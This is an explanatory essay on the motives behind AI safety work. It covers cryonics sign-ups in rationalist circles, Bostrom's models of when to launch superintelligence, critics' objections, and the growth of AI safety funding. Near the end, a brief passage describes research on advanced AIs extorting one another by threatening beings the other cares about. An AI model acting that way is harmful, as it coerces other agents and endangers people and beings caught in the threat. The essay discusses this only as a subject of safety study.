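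If the institute had about 20 researchers at the time, three would be 15%, close to the 13% among LessWrong's long-standing members. Others may have signed up without telling a journalist. Still, this was one of the most influential groups in the field. Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" makes the impartial case for reducing existential risk, but he also paid for his own chance of revival, so a person's published argument is a poor guide to whether they have a cryonics contract.

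Bostrom and Sandberg both came to the subject through the transhumanist circles of the 1990s, so their cryonics contracts are weak evidence about people who took up AI safety later.

The cryonics organisations have grown slowly. Alcor had a few hundred members in the mid-1990s. Branwen's figures of 1,062 people signed up and 144 preserved date from the mid-2010s, and by the early 2020s Alcor had roughly 1,400 members and about 200 patients. The Cryonics Institute, which Robert Ettinger founded in Michigan in 1976, had about 2,000 members by 2023, but that total includes people who have not yet arranged to pay for preservation. The Brain Preservation Foundation estimated that about 2,500 people worldwide were signed up in 2016, or one person in three million. The 47 LessWrong readers made up almost 2% of them.

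More people had cryonics contracts in the 2020s than when the Extropians were at their height. But these totals are not broken down by occupation, and a few hundred extra members could all be people with no interest in AI.

### Changed minds or changed membership

The share of AI safety workers with cryonics contracts could fall in two ways. Some could cancel, or drop plans to sign up. Or the early workers could keep their contracts while the field recruited people from communities where cryonics was less common.

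Suppose, for illustration, that 20 people worked on AI risk in 2008, 16 of them from Extropian or rationalist circles, and that 1,000 people work on it now, 200 of them from those circles. If 13% of the people from those circles have a cryonics contract in both years, and nobody else does, the number of contracts rises from about two to 26. The share of AI risk workers with one falls from about 10% to under 3% without anyone changing their mind.

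The LessWrong surveys fit this second account better than the first. Among the site's readers, neither the share signed up for cryonics nor the average estimate of its chance of success has clearly dropped. Effective altruism does not appear to have displaced cryonics either. The 2023 survey recorded the highest share of sign-ups so far, and 28% of its respondents considered themselves effective altruists, while another 35% said they partly did.

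New recruits to AI safety are also probably less keen on cryonics than the early readers because they come from different groups. *2011 Survey Results* found that women and older people were more doubtful about such ideas. On average, men put the chance that someone then alive would reach 1,000 at 25%, and women put it at 9%. That year, 89% of respondents were men and half were 25 or younger. A field that hires more women, or more people in mid-career, would have proportionally fewer cryonicists even if each group's opinions stayed the same.

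Even the LessWrong figures do not track the same people over time. In 2023, 65% of respondents said they had not taken an earlier survey. The percentages would look just as steady if early members had lost interest and left, and equally enthusiastic newcomers had replaced them.

The surveys have another weakness as evidence about AI safety, because most respondents have never worked on it. In 2011 only 43 respondents (3.9%) worked in AI of any kind, while 180 named unfriendly AI as the existential risk they feared most. By 2023, 82 worked in AI, or 16% of those who gave an occupation, but that category includes programmers who build commercial AI products. If those 82 had signed up for cryonics at the same rate as other respondents, about four would have had contracts, too few to tell whether people in AI differ from other readers.

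In the best-known surveys of AI researchers, the research group AI Impacts has asked thousands of them when they expect advanced AI and how likely it is to end in human extinction. The surveys of effective altruists cover which causes deserve more money. Neither set of surveys includes questions about people's motives, and no published survey of AI safety researchers seems to include questions about cryonics.

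Donations roughly indicate readers' priorities. In 2012 respondents reported giving an average of $309 to the Singularity Institute and its offshoot, the Center for Applied Rationality, which taught reasoning skills, and $13 to charities working on ageing. The median gift to each was zero, and the $309 average depends on a few very large donations. Readers' charitable money was therefore already going to AI and rationality when three in ten of them had a cryonics contract or wanted one.

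## How does the motive affect how fast AI should be built?

Protecting everyone who could ever live justifies very long delays in building superintelligence if the delays make extinction less likely. Concern for people alive now usually justifies shorter delays of months or years, though sometimes a decade or more, because people die during the wait. For someone who wants to survive personally, how long to wait depends heavily on age. Nick Bostrom has argued for patience for the sake of future generations and, much later, for moving quickly to benefit people alive now.

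### The case for patience

In 2000 Yudkowsky objected to delay because living people would die of old age in the meantime. In 2003 Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* described a far larger loss from delay, since stars are burning fuel that an advanced civilisation could use to support happy lives. He estimated that each second's delay in settling the nearby galaxies would lose about 100 trillion potential lives, even if everyone in that civilisation had an ordinary human body.

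Bostrom concluded that this favors safety over haste. Suppose that the usable future lasts a billion years and that every year of it is equally valuable. A delay of ten million years would lose 1% of that future, so reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of about that length. The figure is slightly higher if survival is uncertain, because a delay loses nothing if humanity dies out anyway. If the chance of survival rises from 80% to 81%, the break-even delay is about 12 million years.

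Nobody could realistically delay superintelligence for nearly that long. People might change the date by years or decades, and on this view the loss from doing so is trivial compared with even a tiny change in risk. Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should try to maximise the safety of technological development rather than its pace.

The argument depends on counting distant years as much as near ones. If each year counts for 3% less than the one before, a rate economists often use, the billion-year future is worth only about 33 present years. The improvement from 80% to 81% would then justify a delay of five months. Most philosophers who defend the impartial view reject such discounting because they think a person's welfare does not matter less if they are born later.

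Waiting also exposes humanity to other dangers, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. In a simple model Damon Binder built in 2021, humanity should wait as long as safety work improves its odds faster than other dangers worsen them.

### What Bostrom said about living people before 2026

*Astronomical Waste* separately considers the person-affecting view. If none of the six billion people then alive would live to see space settled, Bostrom reasoned, extinction would shorten their lives by an average of perhaps 40 years. That would be a terrible loss, but of roughly the same order as the losses from poverty and disease. Someone who held the person-affecting view should therefore consider existential risk very important, but not more important than everything else.

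Bostrom then questioned the assumption that no living person would benefit. People alive today might live for an enormously long time if the Singularity came within their lifetimes or medicine halted ageing. Existential risk would then matter much more to them, but so would speed, because they would have to survive until one of these happened. In his abstract, he writes that person-affecting utilitarians should accept a modified version of his conclusion about safety.

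Bostrom returned to this conflict in 2014, in the strategy chapter of *Superintelligence*. Almost everyone now alive will die within a century or so by default, and a superintelligence that turned out well could greatly extend their lives. He therefore thought their interests favoured faster progress, even if it somewhat raised existential risk. He did not put numbers on this, and it takes up little of the book. On the last page he calls reducing existential risk the principal moral priority, "at least from an impersonal and secular perspective".

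### The surgery comparison

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people who already exist. He rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette because, unlike someone who declines to play, people who decline to build superintelligence will still die, at a rate of about 170,000 a day. He compares them to a patient with severe heart disease who is offered an operation that might kill the patient at once, when the disease is certain to do so eventually.

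His simplest model compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that a superintelligence that went well would cure ageing and keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would still die in accidents, but at that rate they would live for another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone immediately, building it raises life expectancy when:

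(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

The condition holds for any risk below about 97%. Bostrom calls the 1,400-year estimate conservative because it excludes uploading and any progress against accidents and suicide.

The threshold falls quickly if the benefits are smaller. Suppose that superintelligence does not cure ageing and people get 60 more years instead of 40. The gain is then only 20 years, and the acceptable risk falls to 33%. The general rule is:

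acceptable risk = 1 − (*q*<sub>0</sub> × *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*q*<sub>1</sub> × *m*<sub>0</sub>)

Here *m*<sub>0</sub> is the yearly chance of death without superintelligence and *m*<sub>1</sub> the yearly chance with it, while *q*<sub>0</sub> and *q*<sub>1</sub> measure how good a year of life is in each case. If life also became twice as good, the 33% threshold would rise to 67%, and if it became ten times as good, to 93%. With 1,400 years to gain, better quality raises the threshold only slightly, because it is already close to 100%.

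The model assumes that waiting cannot make superintelligence safer. A patient might accept a 50% risk of dying in surgery if the only alternative was no operation, but should still prefer to wait a month for a surgeon with a 10% death rate. The 97% figure is therefore of little help in deciding when to build superintelligence.

### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model lets safety researchers reduce the danger over time. People who wait get the ordinary years of life before the launch, and those still alive when it comes get 1,400 more if it succeeds. He assumes a constant 2.5% yearly chance of death before superintelligence, which matches an average of 40 remaining years. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to:

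(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*)

where *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by a tenth of its current level each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the formula gives 18.6%. On these assumptions, people alive now would do best to launch as soon as the chance of universal death was below 18.6%. Applying the formula to other cases gives the delays in the table.

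| Risk if launched today | Risk falls by 1% of its level each year | Falls by 10% | Falls by 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | no delay | no delay | 7 months |
| 20% | no delay | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | no delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years |

There is little reason to wait if the risk falls very slowly, and the wait is short if it falls very quickly. The longest delays come when the initial risk is high and falls slowly, but fast enough to make waiting worthwhile. Even after such a delay, the launch may be very dangerous. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, people wait more than nine years and then accept an almost one in five chance of extinction.

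An impartial view favors much longer delays. For a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the delay in the table is eight months. If the future lasts a billion years and humanity faces no other threats, the best delay on the impartial view would be about 160 years, by which time the risk would be about one in 100 million. If other dangers had a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, the best delay would be about 29 years, leaving a risk of just under 1%. At the current rate, about 1.8 billion people would die during those 29 years.

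### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds three features of people's preferences that the life-expectancy model leaves out. The table shows how they change two of the cases above, with the risk still falling by 10% of its level each year. Each row includes the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption | Best delay if today's risk is 20% | Best delay if today's risk is 50% |
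|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Each year counts for 3% less than the one before | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life is twice as good after a successful launch | no delay | 6.7 years |
| Extra years lose value as people get more of them | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting favours patience here because most of the 1,400 years lie far in the future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, they are worth about 33 present years, compared with about 18 for the 40 years people already expect. The acceptable risk of building superintelligence now, rather than never, falls from 97% to 44%. The 97% figure in Bostrom's paper therefore depends on valuing a year of life in the 3200s as highly as one in the 2030s.

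The promise of a better life favours haste, since each year of delay is spent living the worse one. But with 3% discounting and risk falling by a tenth a year, even an infinitely good life afterwards would not justify an immediate launch if the risk was above 34%, because people would still want to improve their chances of reaching that life.

The last row accounts for risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin toss between immediate death and twice their remaining lifespan, which suggests that they value the first decades more than later ones. Bostrom uses estimates from health economics of how fast the value of extra years declines. He finds that accounting for this decline lengthens delays without changing the general pattern.

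### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety research probably won't progress at a constant speed. Bostrom expects researchers to learn most just after they have a system capable of becoming superintelligent but before anyone deploys it widely, because they can then test the system itself and use its help with safety work. In his scenarios, risk falls at an annual rate of 70% during a brief first period, then 25%, then 5% or 10%, and finally 2%.

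Under these assumptions, the best plan for people now alive is often to develop the capability quickly and then pause for a few months or years. Bostrom's slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some scenarios it is worth speeding up the earlier stage to reach the productive period sooner. Tests could improve on a fixed pause, but only if developers are willing to act on the results, launching early if the system keeps passing and holding it back if it keeps failing.

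Bostrom also lists ways a campaign for a pause could backfire. A pause might come too early and make people unwilling to accept one later, push the work into military projects or less careful countries, or become permanent. He is most favourable to a leading company pausing by using up its own head start, because such a pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he says such leads are currently only a few months.

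The plan relies heavily on the burst of safety progress, which nobody has yet observed in a system of this kind. Without it, people would have hurried towards a dangerous system and learned little by pausing there.

### One year's delay

The difference between the motives is clearest in a single decision about whether to wait one more year before launching superintelligence. Suppose that launching today carries a 20% risk of killing everyone and that, as in Bostrom's model, the yearly death rate is 2.5% before superintelligence and 0.07% after.

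Of every 100 people now alive, 2.5 would die during a one-year wait. Launching AI today would have saved 80% of them on average, so waiting loses the equivalent of 2.0 lives per 100. The people who wait also get a year of ordinary life first, which is worth 1/1,400 as much as being saved, or 0.07 lives per 100. Waiting is therefore better only if the risk falls by more than about 1.9 percentage points during the year. This threshold is *m*<sub>0</sub> × (1 − risk) − *m*<sub>1</sub>, where *m*<sub>0</sub> is the annual death rate and *m*<sub>1</sub> is the relative value of the year of ordinary life. The full formula for a whole year gives 1.95.

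On the impartial view, if the future would last a billion years, delaying AI by a year loses one billionth of it, and only in the 80% of cases where humanity survives. The delay is therefore justified if it lowers the risk by more than 0.8 in a billion, or 0.00000008 percentage points. This is about 24 million times smaller than the 1.9-point reduction needed to justify the delay for people alive today. If other dangers add a 0.1% chance of extinction during the year, the required reduction rises to 0.08 percentage points, still far below 1.9.

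The same method gives an answer for individuals, using their own chance of dying in the next year.

| Whose interests count | Chance of death in the next year | Fall in risk needed to justify waiting a year (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| An American aged 25 | about 0.1% | 0.01 |
| Everyone alive, at the actual world death rate | 0.75% | 0.5 |
| An American aged 60 | about 1% | 0.7 |
| Everyone alive, in Bostrom's model | 2.5% | 1.9 |
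| An American aged 80 | about 5% | 3.9 |
| Everyone who could ever live | – | 0.00000008, or 0.08 with other dangers |

The second row shows a weakness in the model. Bostrom uses an annual death rate of 2.5%, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day implies about 0.75%, less than a third of that. His rate gives the right average lifespan, but it spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people now alive are young and will die decades from now. The model therefore overestimates the lives lost in a short delay. At the actual death rate, a fall in risk of one percentage point a year would be enough to justify waiting. In a population of eight billion, waiting a year would save 80 million lives on average and lose 48 million. At Bostrom's rate it would lose 160 million, and launching would look better.

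Many early AI risk workers were in their teens or twenties, so a selfish wish to live for centuries should have made them cautious once they believed the danger was real and waiting could reduce it. Bostrom accepts that the interests of the young and the old conflict. He adds that the sick and the poor, like the old, have more to gain from an early launch, so a policy that gave extra weight to the worst off would delay the launch less.

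Bostrom considers one view that would instead favour a longer wait for superintelligence. Some people think that a life is complete at about 70 and that extra years add little. If so, the old would gain little from superintelligence, while the young would risk losing a normal life. Bostrom replies that old age seems unattractive mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

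### How longer lives make patience cheaper

If fewer people died each year, delaying superintelligence would do less harm. Bostrom imagines learning that medicine, without help from superintelligence, will cut age-related decline by 90% within five years. It might then make sense to wait 50 years, because the chance of dying in that time would be about the same as the chance of dying in less than ten years today. Ageing research and AI safety work would then support each other, as Geddes supposed in 2004.

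Cryonics would have the same effect, at least for people who had signed up for it. If everyone who died during the wait had a 50% chance of revival after a successful launch, a year's delay would need to reduce risk by only 0.9 percentage points to be justified, instead of 1.9. At the 10% chance that the median LessWrong respondent gives, it would need to reduce risk by 1.7 points. Several readers complained that Bostrom's paper did not discuss brain preservation. He replied that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would be a good way to lengthen the best delay for existing people. He thought there was a decent chance that current preservation methods worked, but very few people had signed up, and he expected the social obstacles to remain formidable.

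### Growth against extinction

In "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024), the economist Charles Jones asked how much risk is worth taking for more wealth. In his basic example, AI raises people's consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. A planner decides how many years to use it before switching it off for good.

Jones starts from the estimate that a year of life is worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. As people get richer, an extra year of life becomes more valuable to them relative to extra consumption. The planner should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because a 1% chance of losing that year then cancels out a 10% rise in consumption.

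How long the planner uses AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If doubling someone's income halves the value of an extra dollar to them, the planner uses AI for 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, but the chance of extinction over that time is one in three. If doubling their income cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter, the planner stops after about four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of about 4%.

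Jones then also lets AI lower death rates, which, as Bostrom notes, greatly increases the risk the planner will tolerate. Someone who is already rich gains little from more money but may still gain a lot from another century of healthy life. Much of the case for accepting a high risk therefore comes from the hope of longer lives, and a cautious planner who expected only wealth from AI would stop early.

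In Jones's model, AI is equally dangerous every year, so the planner can reduce the total risk only by using it for less time. In Bostrom's, the danger comes all at once, at launch, and safety work reduces it beforehand. Both models leave out outcomes worse than death. Several readers raised this against Bostrom, since a technology that can keep people healthy for centuries could also keep them in servitude or pain for as long. If such outcomes are at all likely, life expectancy is the wrong thing to maximise.

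### Who gets the extra years?

Some of the strongest objections to Bostrom's calculations concern what their averages hide. He writes in a footnote that the risk in his model could also mean the expected share of the population that dies. One reader pointed out that, in the model, launching AI with a 97% chance of killing everyone is therefore equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second option horrifying, yet anyone who cares even slightly about the future should prefer it, because the 240 million survivors could have descendants.

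Bostrom answered that the simple model showed only that a launch would raise life expectancy under the stated assumptions, and was never meant to show that a 97% risk was acceptable. His later models drop some of those assumptions. He also saw a moral difference between killing people and allowing a technology to develop, and some people object to unequal results even when everybody had the same chance beforehand. The reader replied that the later models still accept high risks, and gave the example of a 50% danger that falls by 5% of its level each year. Under the model without discounting, people should launch after about nine years, when the risk is still 32%.

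Another reader doubted that everyone would get the longer life. If only one person in ten could have the treatment and the rest kept their ordinary 40 years, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years. The acceptable risk when choosing between launching now and never launching would then fall from 97% to 77%. If only one in a hundred could have it, the acceptable risk would be 25%. Even these figures overstate the case for launching, because the other 99 would risk death and gain nothing.

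### Children, consent and the end of the world

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström criticises Bostrom's choice of subject. He counts Bostrom among the thinkers who most influenced him on AI, and is appalled that a leading advocate of reducing existential risk has written a case for building AI quickly. Bostrom says he considers only existing people and leaves the impersonal analysis for future work. Häggström calls this a "deniability clause", since Bostrom can disown any reckless conclusion as a mere calculation. He argues that a scholar is responsible for what he chooses to publish first, especially if superintelligence might arrive before the rest of the analysis.

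Häggström also objects that Bostrom counts people's well-being rather than what they want. Häggström doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. He offers no survey, but if he is right, launching at a 20% risk would override most people's wishes to give them a benefit they had not asked for. He thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he notes that Bostrom's paper does not mention consent. Bostrom has said that working out what serves people's interests is separate from deciding who should make the choice. In Bostrom's surgery comparison, the patient presumably makes the final decision.

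Other readers argued that existing people care about more than their own welfare, since they also want their children to live and the world to continue. Bostrom's paper does discuss families. He suggests that grandparents may want a delay for the sake of their grandchildren, who have time to wait, while younger people may want to hurry for the sake of their parents. He thinks these concerns roughly cancel out. This seems right for living relatives, but it leaves out the wish to have grandchildren and the wish for humanity to outlast oneself.

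It is uncertain how common that wish is. The psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber reported in 2019 that most people they questioned did not consider extinction uniquely bad compared with a disaster that killed 80% of humanity. But most did consider it uniquely bad when asked to suppose that humanity, if it survived, would have a long and very good future.

Even modest concern for later generations can justify waiting much longer to launch AI. One reader adapted Bostrom's model to people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of those generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its level each year, purely self-interested people would launch after about nine years and expect to live another 774 years on average. If they gave up a tenth of that, they could wait almost 22 years, and the risk at launch would be 16% instead of 32%.

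Bostrom agreed that existing people have such wishes. He said the wish for the world not to end belonged in an analysis of how to minimise existential risk. He had set that analysis aside because the paper was already long, and said he might never write it. He also said he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He treats it as one voice in a "moral parliament", his term for letting several ethical theories influence a decision instead of following only one. His earlier papers had worked out the impersonal view by itself, and he argued that governments are even further from following the impersonal view than the person-affecting one.

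His critics answered that parts of the paper do not read like an exercise. Its title and framework limit it to existing people, and it warns that the analysis does not on its own support any policy. But the conclusion states without qualification that surgery is the appropriate analogy for building superintelligence. On the impersonal view the analogy fails, because other people survive when a patient dies in surgery, while a failed launch might kill everyone.

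## What changed in research and funding?

Around 2013 the Singularity Institute put off building a superintelligence and concentrated on the mathematics of making one safe. Over the next decade, new funders expanded AI safety work to include neural networks, government policy and training programs. They also funded work on engineered pandemics, which they saw as another existential risk. Yearly giving to AI safety rose from about half a million dollars to more than half a billion. Most of this would probably have happened whatever the funders' motives, because AI improved and richer donors arrived. The new motive shows most clearly in the other causes AI safety donors support and in a small body of research on preventing vast suffering.

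### When the institute meant to build the machine itself

In April 2001 Yudkowsky announced that the Singularity Institute had become a tax-exempt charity. The Foresight Institute's notice, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, gives the charity's long-term purpose as "to directly implement the Singularity" by designing and teaching the first AI to surpass humans. Foresight promoted Drexler's nanotechnology, and Yudkowsky was one of its senior associates.

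In his 1999 plan, Yudkowsky expected to start with one or two full-time developers and grow to a couple of dozen staff, who could probably finish the work if they had unlimited time. They would run the final program on rented supercomputers. He wanted supporters to oppose AI regulation, or evade it if it passed, and thought some laws might force the project to move to Australia or China.

The institute did try to write software. It launched a programming language called Flare in 2001 and cancelled it in 2003. In 2008 it helped fund OpenCog, an open-source attempt at general AI led by Goertzel.

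Life extension, uploading and nanotechnology were hopes of the wider movement more than parts of the institute's own programme. Yudkowsky's plan treated nanotechnology as a danger to outrun. The institute sponsored transhumanist conferences in 2004 and 2005, and presented its ideas at a life extension conference. But *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), a LessWrong reader's study of its tax filings for 2002 to 2009, describes spending on AI research, salaries, the Singularity Summit and a fellowship scheme, and mentions no project on ageing or cryonics. Anyone who wanted those had to pay for them separately. The reader who did the study was already an Alcor member and donor, and decided to give to the institute as well.

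The institute's official statements of purpose, which Timelines Wiki collects, changed in stages. Until 2006 the purpose was to create a Friendly, self-improving AI. In 2007 the institute added support for a wider research community. In 2010 it put the theory of safe AI first and added the aim of improving humanity's chances of surviving future technology. The 2013 version lists four activities, the last of which is building a machine, only "as necessary".

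When Karnofsky (2011) interviewed the institute's staff in February 2011, some researchers were studying how a program could keep rewriting its own code without changing its goal. Yudkowsky was turning his blog posts into two books on rationality, and Michael Vassar wanted to assemble experts to make sense of the research on subjects such as nutrition. The staff still hoped to build a Friendly AI, but only once they had the theory and the right team. They thought it could then cost several million dollars a year, while their whole budget was about $500,000.

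### What people worked on afterwards

In April 2013, a few months after the sale of the Singularity Summit, Muehlhauser announced that the institute would do less outreach and more mathematics. The institute held four workshops on logic, probability and reflection (how a program can reason about itself) between November 2012 and September 2013.

The ambition to build a safe superintelligence moved to companies with far more money. DeepMind's founders met Thiel through the Singularity Summit, and he became an early investor. OpenAI followed in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, and both presented themselves as unusually careful builders. Most AI safety researchers now study the kind of systems these companies make.

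Alignment researchers try to get an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. For example, they train models on people's judgements of the models' answers and examine what happens inside the models. AI control researchers assume that a model may be hostile and look for ways to use it without letting it do harm. AI governance researchers work on laws, standards and agreements that might restrain developers. None of this work requires building a superintelligence first, as Yudkowsky had planned to do.

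Effective altruists also began to treat careers as a resource to allocate. The charity 80,000 Hours, which Oxford students founded in 2011 and named after the length of a working life, ranks problems by how much good a person could do by working on them, and it came to put AI risk at or near the top. Funders then paid to train the people who took this advice. In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a Stanford students' side project that became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS). According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the first MATS cohort had five fellows, and the program now takes around 100 at a time. MATS reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time on AI safety and security. Alexander Berger, the letter's author, discloses that his wife works at MATS.

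Open Philanthropy funded pandemic preparedness as a related problem, focusing on engineered germs that could kill far more people than any natural outbreak. It supports protective equipment, safer buildings, systems that detect unfamiliar germs, and rapid development of medicines. It also funds work on mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise.

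### From half a million dollars to half a billion

A few rich people kept the early institute going. In 2007 Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000. In the year before Karnofsky's interview, the institute raised between $500,000 and $700,000. Thiel gave $250,000 of that, between a third and a half of the total.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, began giving around this time. The institute's staff told Karnofsky that Tallinn had spent several days in the San Francisco Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal of its ideas and had found no one. Tallinn and another donor, Edwin Evans, then matched up to $125,000 in gifts from others.

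Open Philanthropy made its first AI safety grant in 2015, adding about $1.2 million to a research competition that Elon Musk was financing. In 2017 it granted OpenAI $30 million, roughly twice what it gave MIRI up to 2022. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* puts Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants from 2017 to 2024 at $336 million, or 12% of its total giving. The money came almost entirely from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

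In November 2025 the organisation renamed itself Coefficient Giving, saying it wanted to advise many more donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Its total giving exceeded $1 billion that year. In September 2026, Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that it had given away $7 billion in total and was on track to give $2 billion that year.

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, has the most recent comparison of funders. The last four rows of the table come from it, and the two totals are sums of its entries. The estimates for 2017 are from the Centre for Effective Altruism, and those for 2019 are from 80,000 Hours.

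| Period | What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | The Singularity Institute's three largest donors | $323,000 |
| 2009 | All the institute's receipts | $631,794 |
| 2017 | All spending on AI safety | about $9 million |
| 2019 | Effective altruists' spending on AI safety | about $40 million |
| 2017–2024 | Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants over eight years | $336 million |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants | $400 million |
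| 2025 | All listed funders | about $550 million |
| 2026, expected | Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants | $1 billion |
| 2026, expected | All listed funders | about $1.8 billion |

Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the listed money in 2025 and may supply about 56% in 2026. Both shares are approximate because some grants pass through two funders and are counted twice, and they exclude safety spending by AI companies and governments. Its share may fall because other funders are expected to give more. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, may go from $60 million to $350 million, and the OpenAI Foundation from nothing to $250 million.

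The $1 billion is a guess. Berger had warned in March that Coefficient Giving's AI grants might not rise dramatically in 2026, because staff might spend their time setting up new organisations. Still, AI safety's share of its giving has grown from about an eighth to about two-fifths in 2025.

The foundation has acknowledged that it supplies a large share of AI safety philanthropy together with Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's fund, and has asked other donors to correct its blind spots. Many of its grantees want less than half of their money to come from any one source.

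More money may soon come from people who work at AI companies. Smith cites an estimate that the planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. If the owners gave away a tenth each year, that would be about $37 billion a year for all causes. Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of safety money therefore depends on those listings. Fortunes made at these companies would then help fund the work of scrutinizing them.

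### The altruists who fear suffering more than extinction

Most people who adopted the impartial motive concluded that humanity's survival mattered above all. Brian Tomasik, an American writer and former software engineer, started from the same concern for everyone who might ever live but chose a different priority. In his essay "Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering", first written in 2011, he argued that if people settle space, they will more likely increase total suffering than reduce it. They might spread wildlife to other planets, and most wild animals die young and painfully. Settlers might also run vast numbers of computer programs that can feel pain, for research, for entertainment or as parts of larger systems.

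In 2013 Tomasik and a group of mostly Swiss effective altruists set up the Foundational Research Institute, which became the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2020. Its researchers fear what they call s-risks, or suffering risks. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, who worked there, defined these in a 2016 essay as risks of suffering far greater than all that has occurred on Earth so far.

On this view, a long future can look excellent and still be a disaster. Suppose 10<sup>17</sup> people live over the next billion years, and 999 in every thousand have good lives, but one in every thousand has a life so wretched that they would rather never have existed. There would be 100 trillion wretched people, more than 800 times the number of people born so far. Someone who gives a wretched life the same weight as a good one would call this future overwhelmingly good. But if one wretched life outweighs more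 than 999 good ones, an empty universe would have been better. Some suffering-focused philosophers go further and hold that no amount of happiness for one person can make up for another's torture.

The same reasoning applies to cryonics. Merkle's table omits the possibility of being revived into a terrible life. If one revival in a thousand led to a long life of misery and the rest to equally long lives of contentment, the bet would be a bad one for anybody who regards the misery as more than 999 times as bad as the contentment is good. The odds that cryonics works at all don't affect this, because they change the chances of both outcomes in the same proportion.

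Tomasik worried that safety research might itself make such futures likelier. An AI whose goals had nothing to do with people might kill them quickly, while one whose goals were almost right might keep them alive in conditions they would hate. OpenAI researchers had a harmless accident of this kind in 2019, when a code change reversed the sign of the reward while they were training a language model to write text that people would rate highly. Raters had given sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to write nothing else.

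Those who value survival reply that most people are glad to be alive and accept a good deal of pain for more life, so giving misery a thousand times the weight of happiness is far from how they judge their own lives. This reply is weakened by the fact that the people who suffer in the example are not the ones who benefit. A second reply comes from the philosopher R. N. Smart, who noted in 1958 that if only the reduction of suffering matters, a ruler who could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly would have a duty to do it. Simon Knutsson, a philosopher sympathetic to suffering-focused ethics, has answered that ordinary utilitarianism has a similar problem, since it would require killing everyone if happier beings could replace them.

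A third reply is that survivors can still improve the future. If people died out, wild animals would go on suffering with nobody able to help them. This reply is persuasive if humane people remain in charge, but s-risk researchers worry most about cases where they don't. A believer in cryonics can say that repairing a frozen brain would take a lot of work, so whoever did it would probably wish the patient well.

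Tomasik did not advise anyone to promote extinction in practice. Because many other people care deeply about humanity's survival, he recommended a compromise in which they pursue it and take stronger precautions against suffering in return. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk have since studied how advanced AIs might threaten one another. One AI could try to extort another by threatening to harm beings the other cares about. Tobias Baumann proposed giving an AI a "surrogate goal", an extra concern with something harmless, so that anyone threatening the AI would target that instead and nobody would suffer if the threat were carried out.

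### Would these changes have come anyway?

The institute probably had to abandon its plan to build a superintelligence whatever its staff wanted. The estimated cost, several million dollars a year, was many times its 2011 budget and proved far too low, since companies now spend billions on computing. Yudkowsky had also stopped trusting that a superintelligence would be kind. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks that underlies today's AI, does not explain this change, because its breakthrough in image recognition came only in late 2012. By then the institute was already holding its mathematics workshops, which were not about neural networks.

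Deep learning explains much of what came later. Researchers in 2005 had no capable model to examine, so they could only theorise. Berger writes that by early 2025 better AI had made safety experiments more productive, and that lack of money and talent had become the main constraint. Coefficient Giving's grants for technical safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Professional researchers would have wanted to do such experiments even without effective altruism, because companies cannot sell models that ignore instructions.

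It is harder to say why supporters of AI safety came to support regulation. The early movement's libertarian politics were a reason to oppose it, and so was the hope of living for centuries, at least for older supporters. Yudkowsky was prepared to evade such laws in 1999, but he now campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence. He defended both positions as ways to save lives, having changed his mind about what superintelligence would do.

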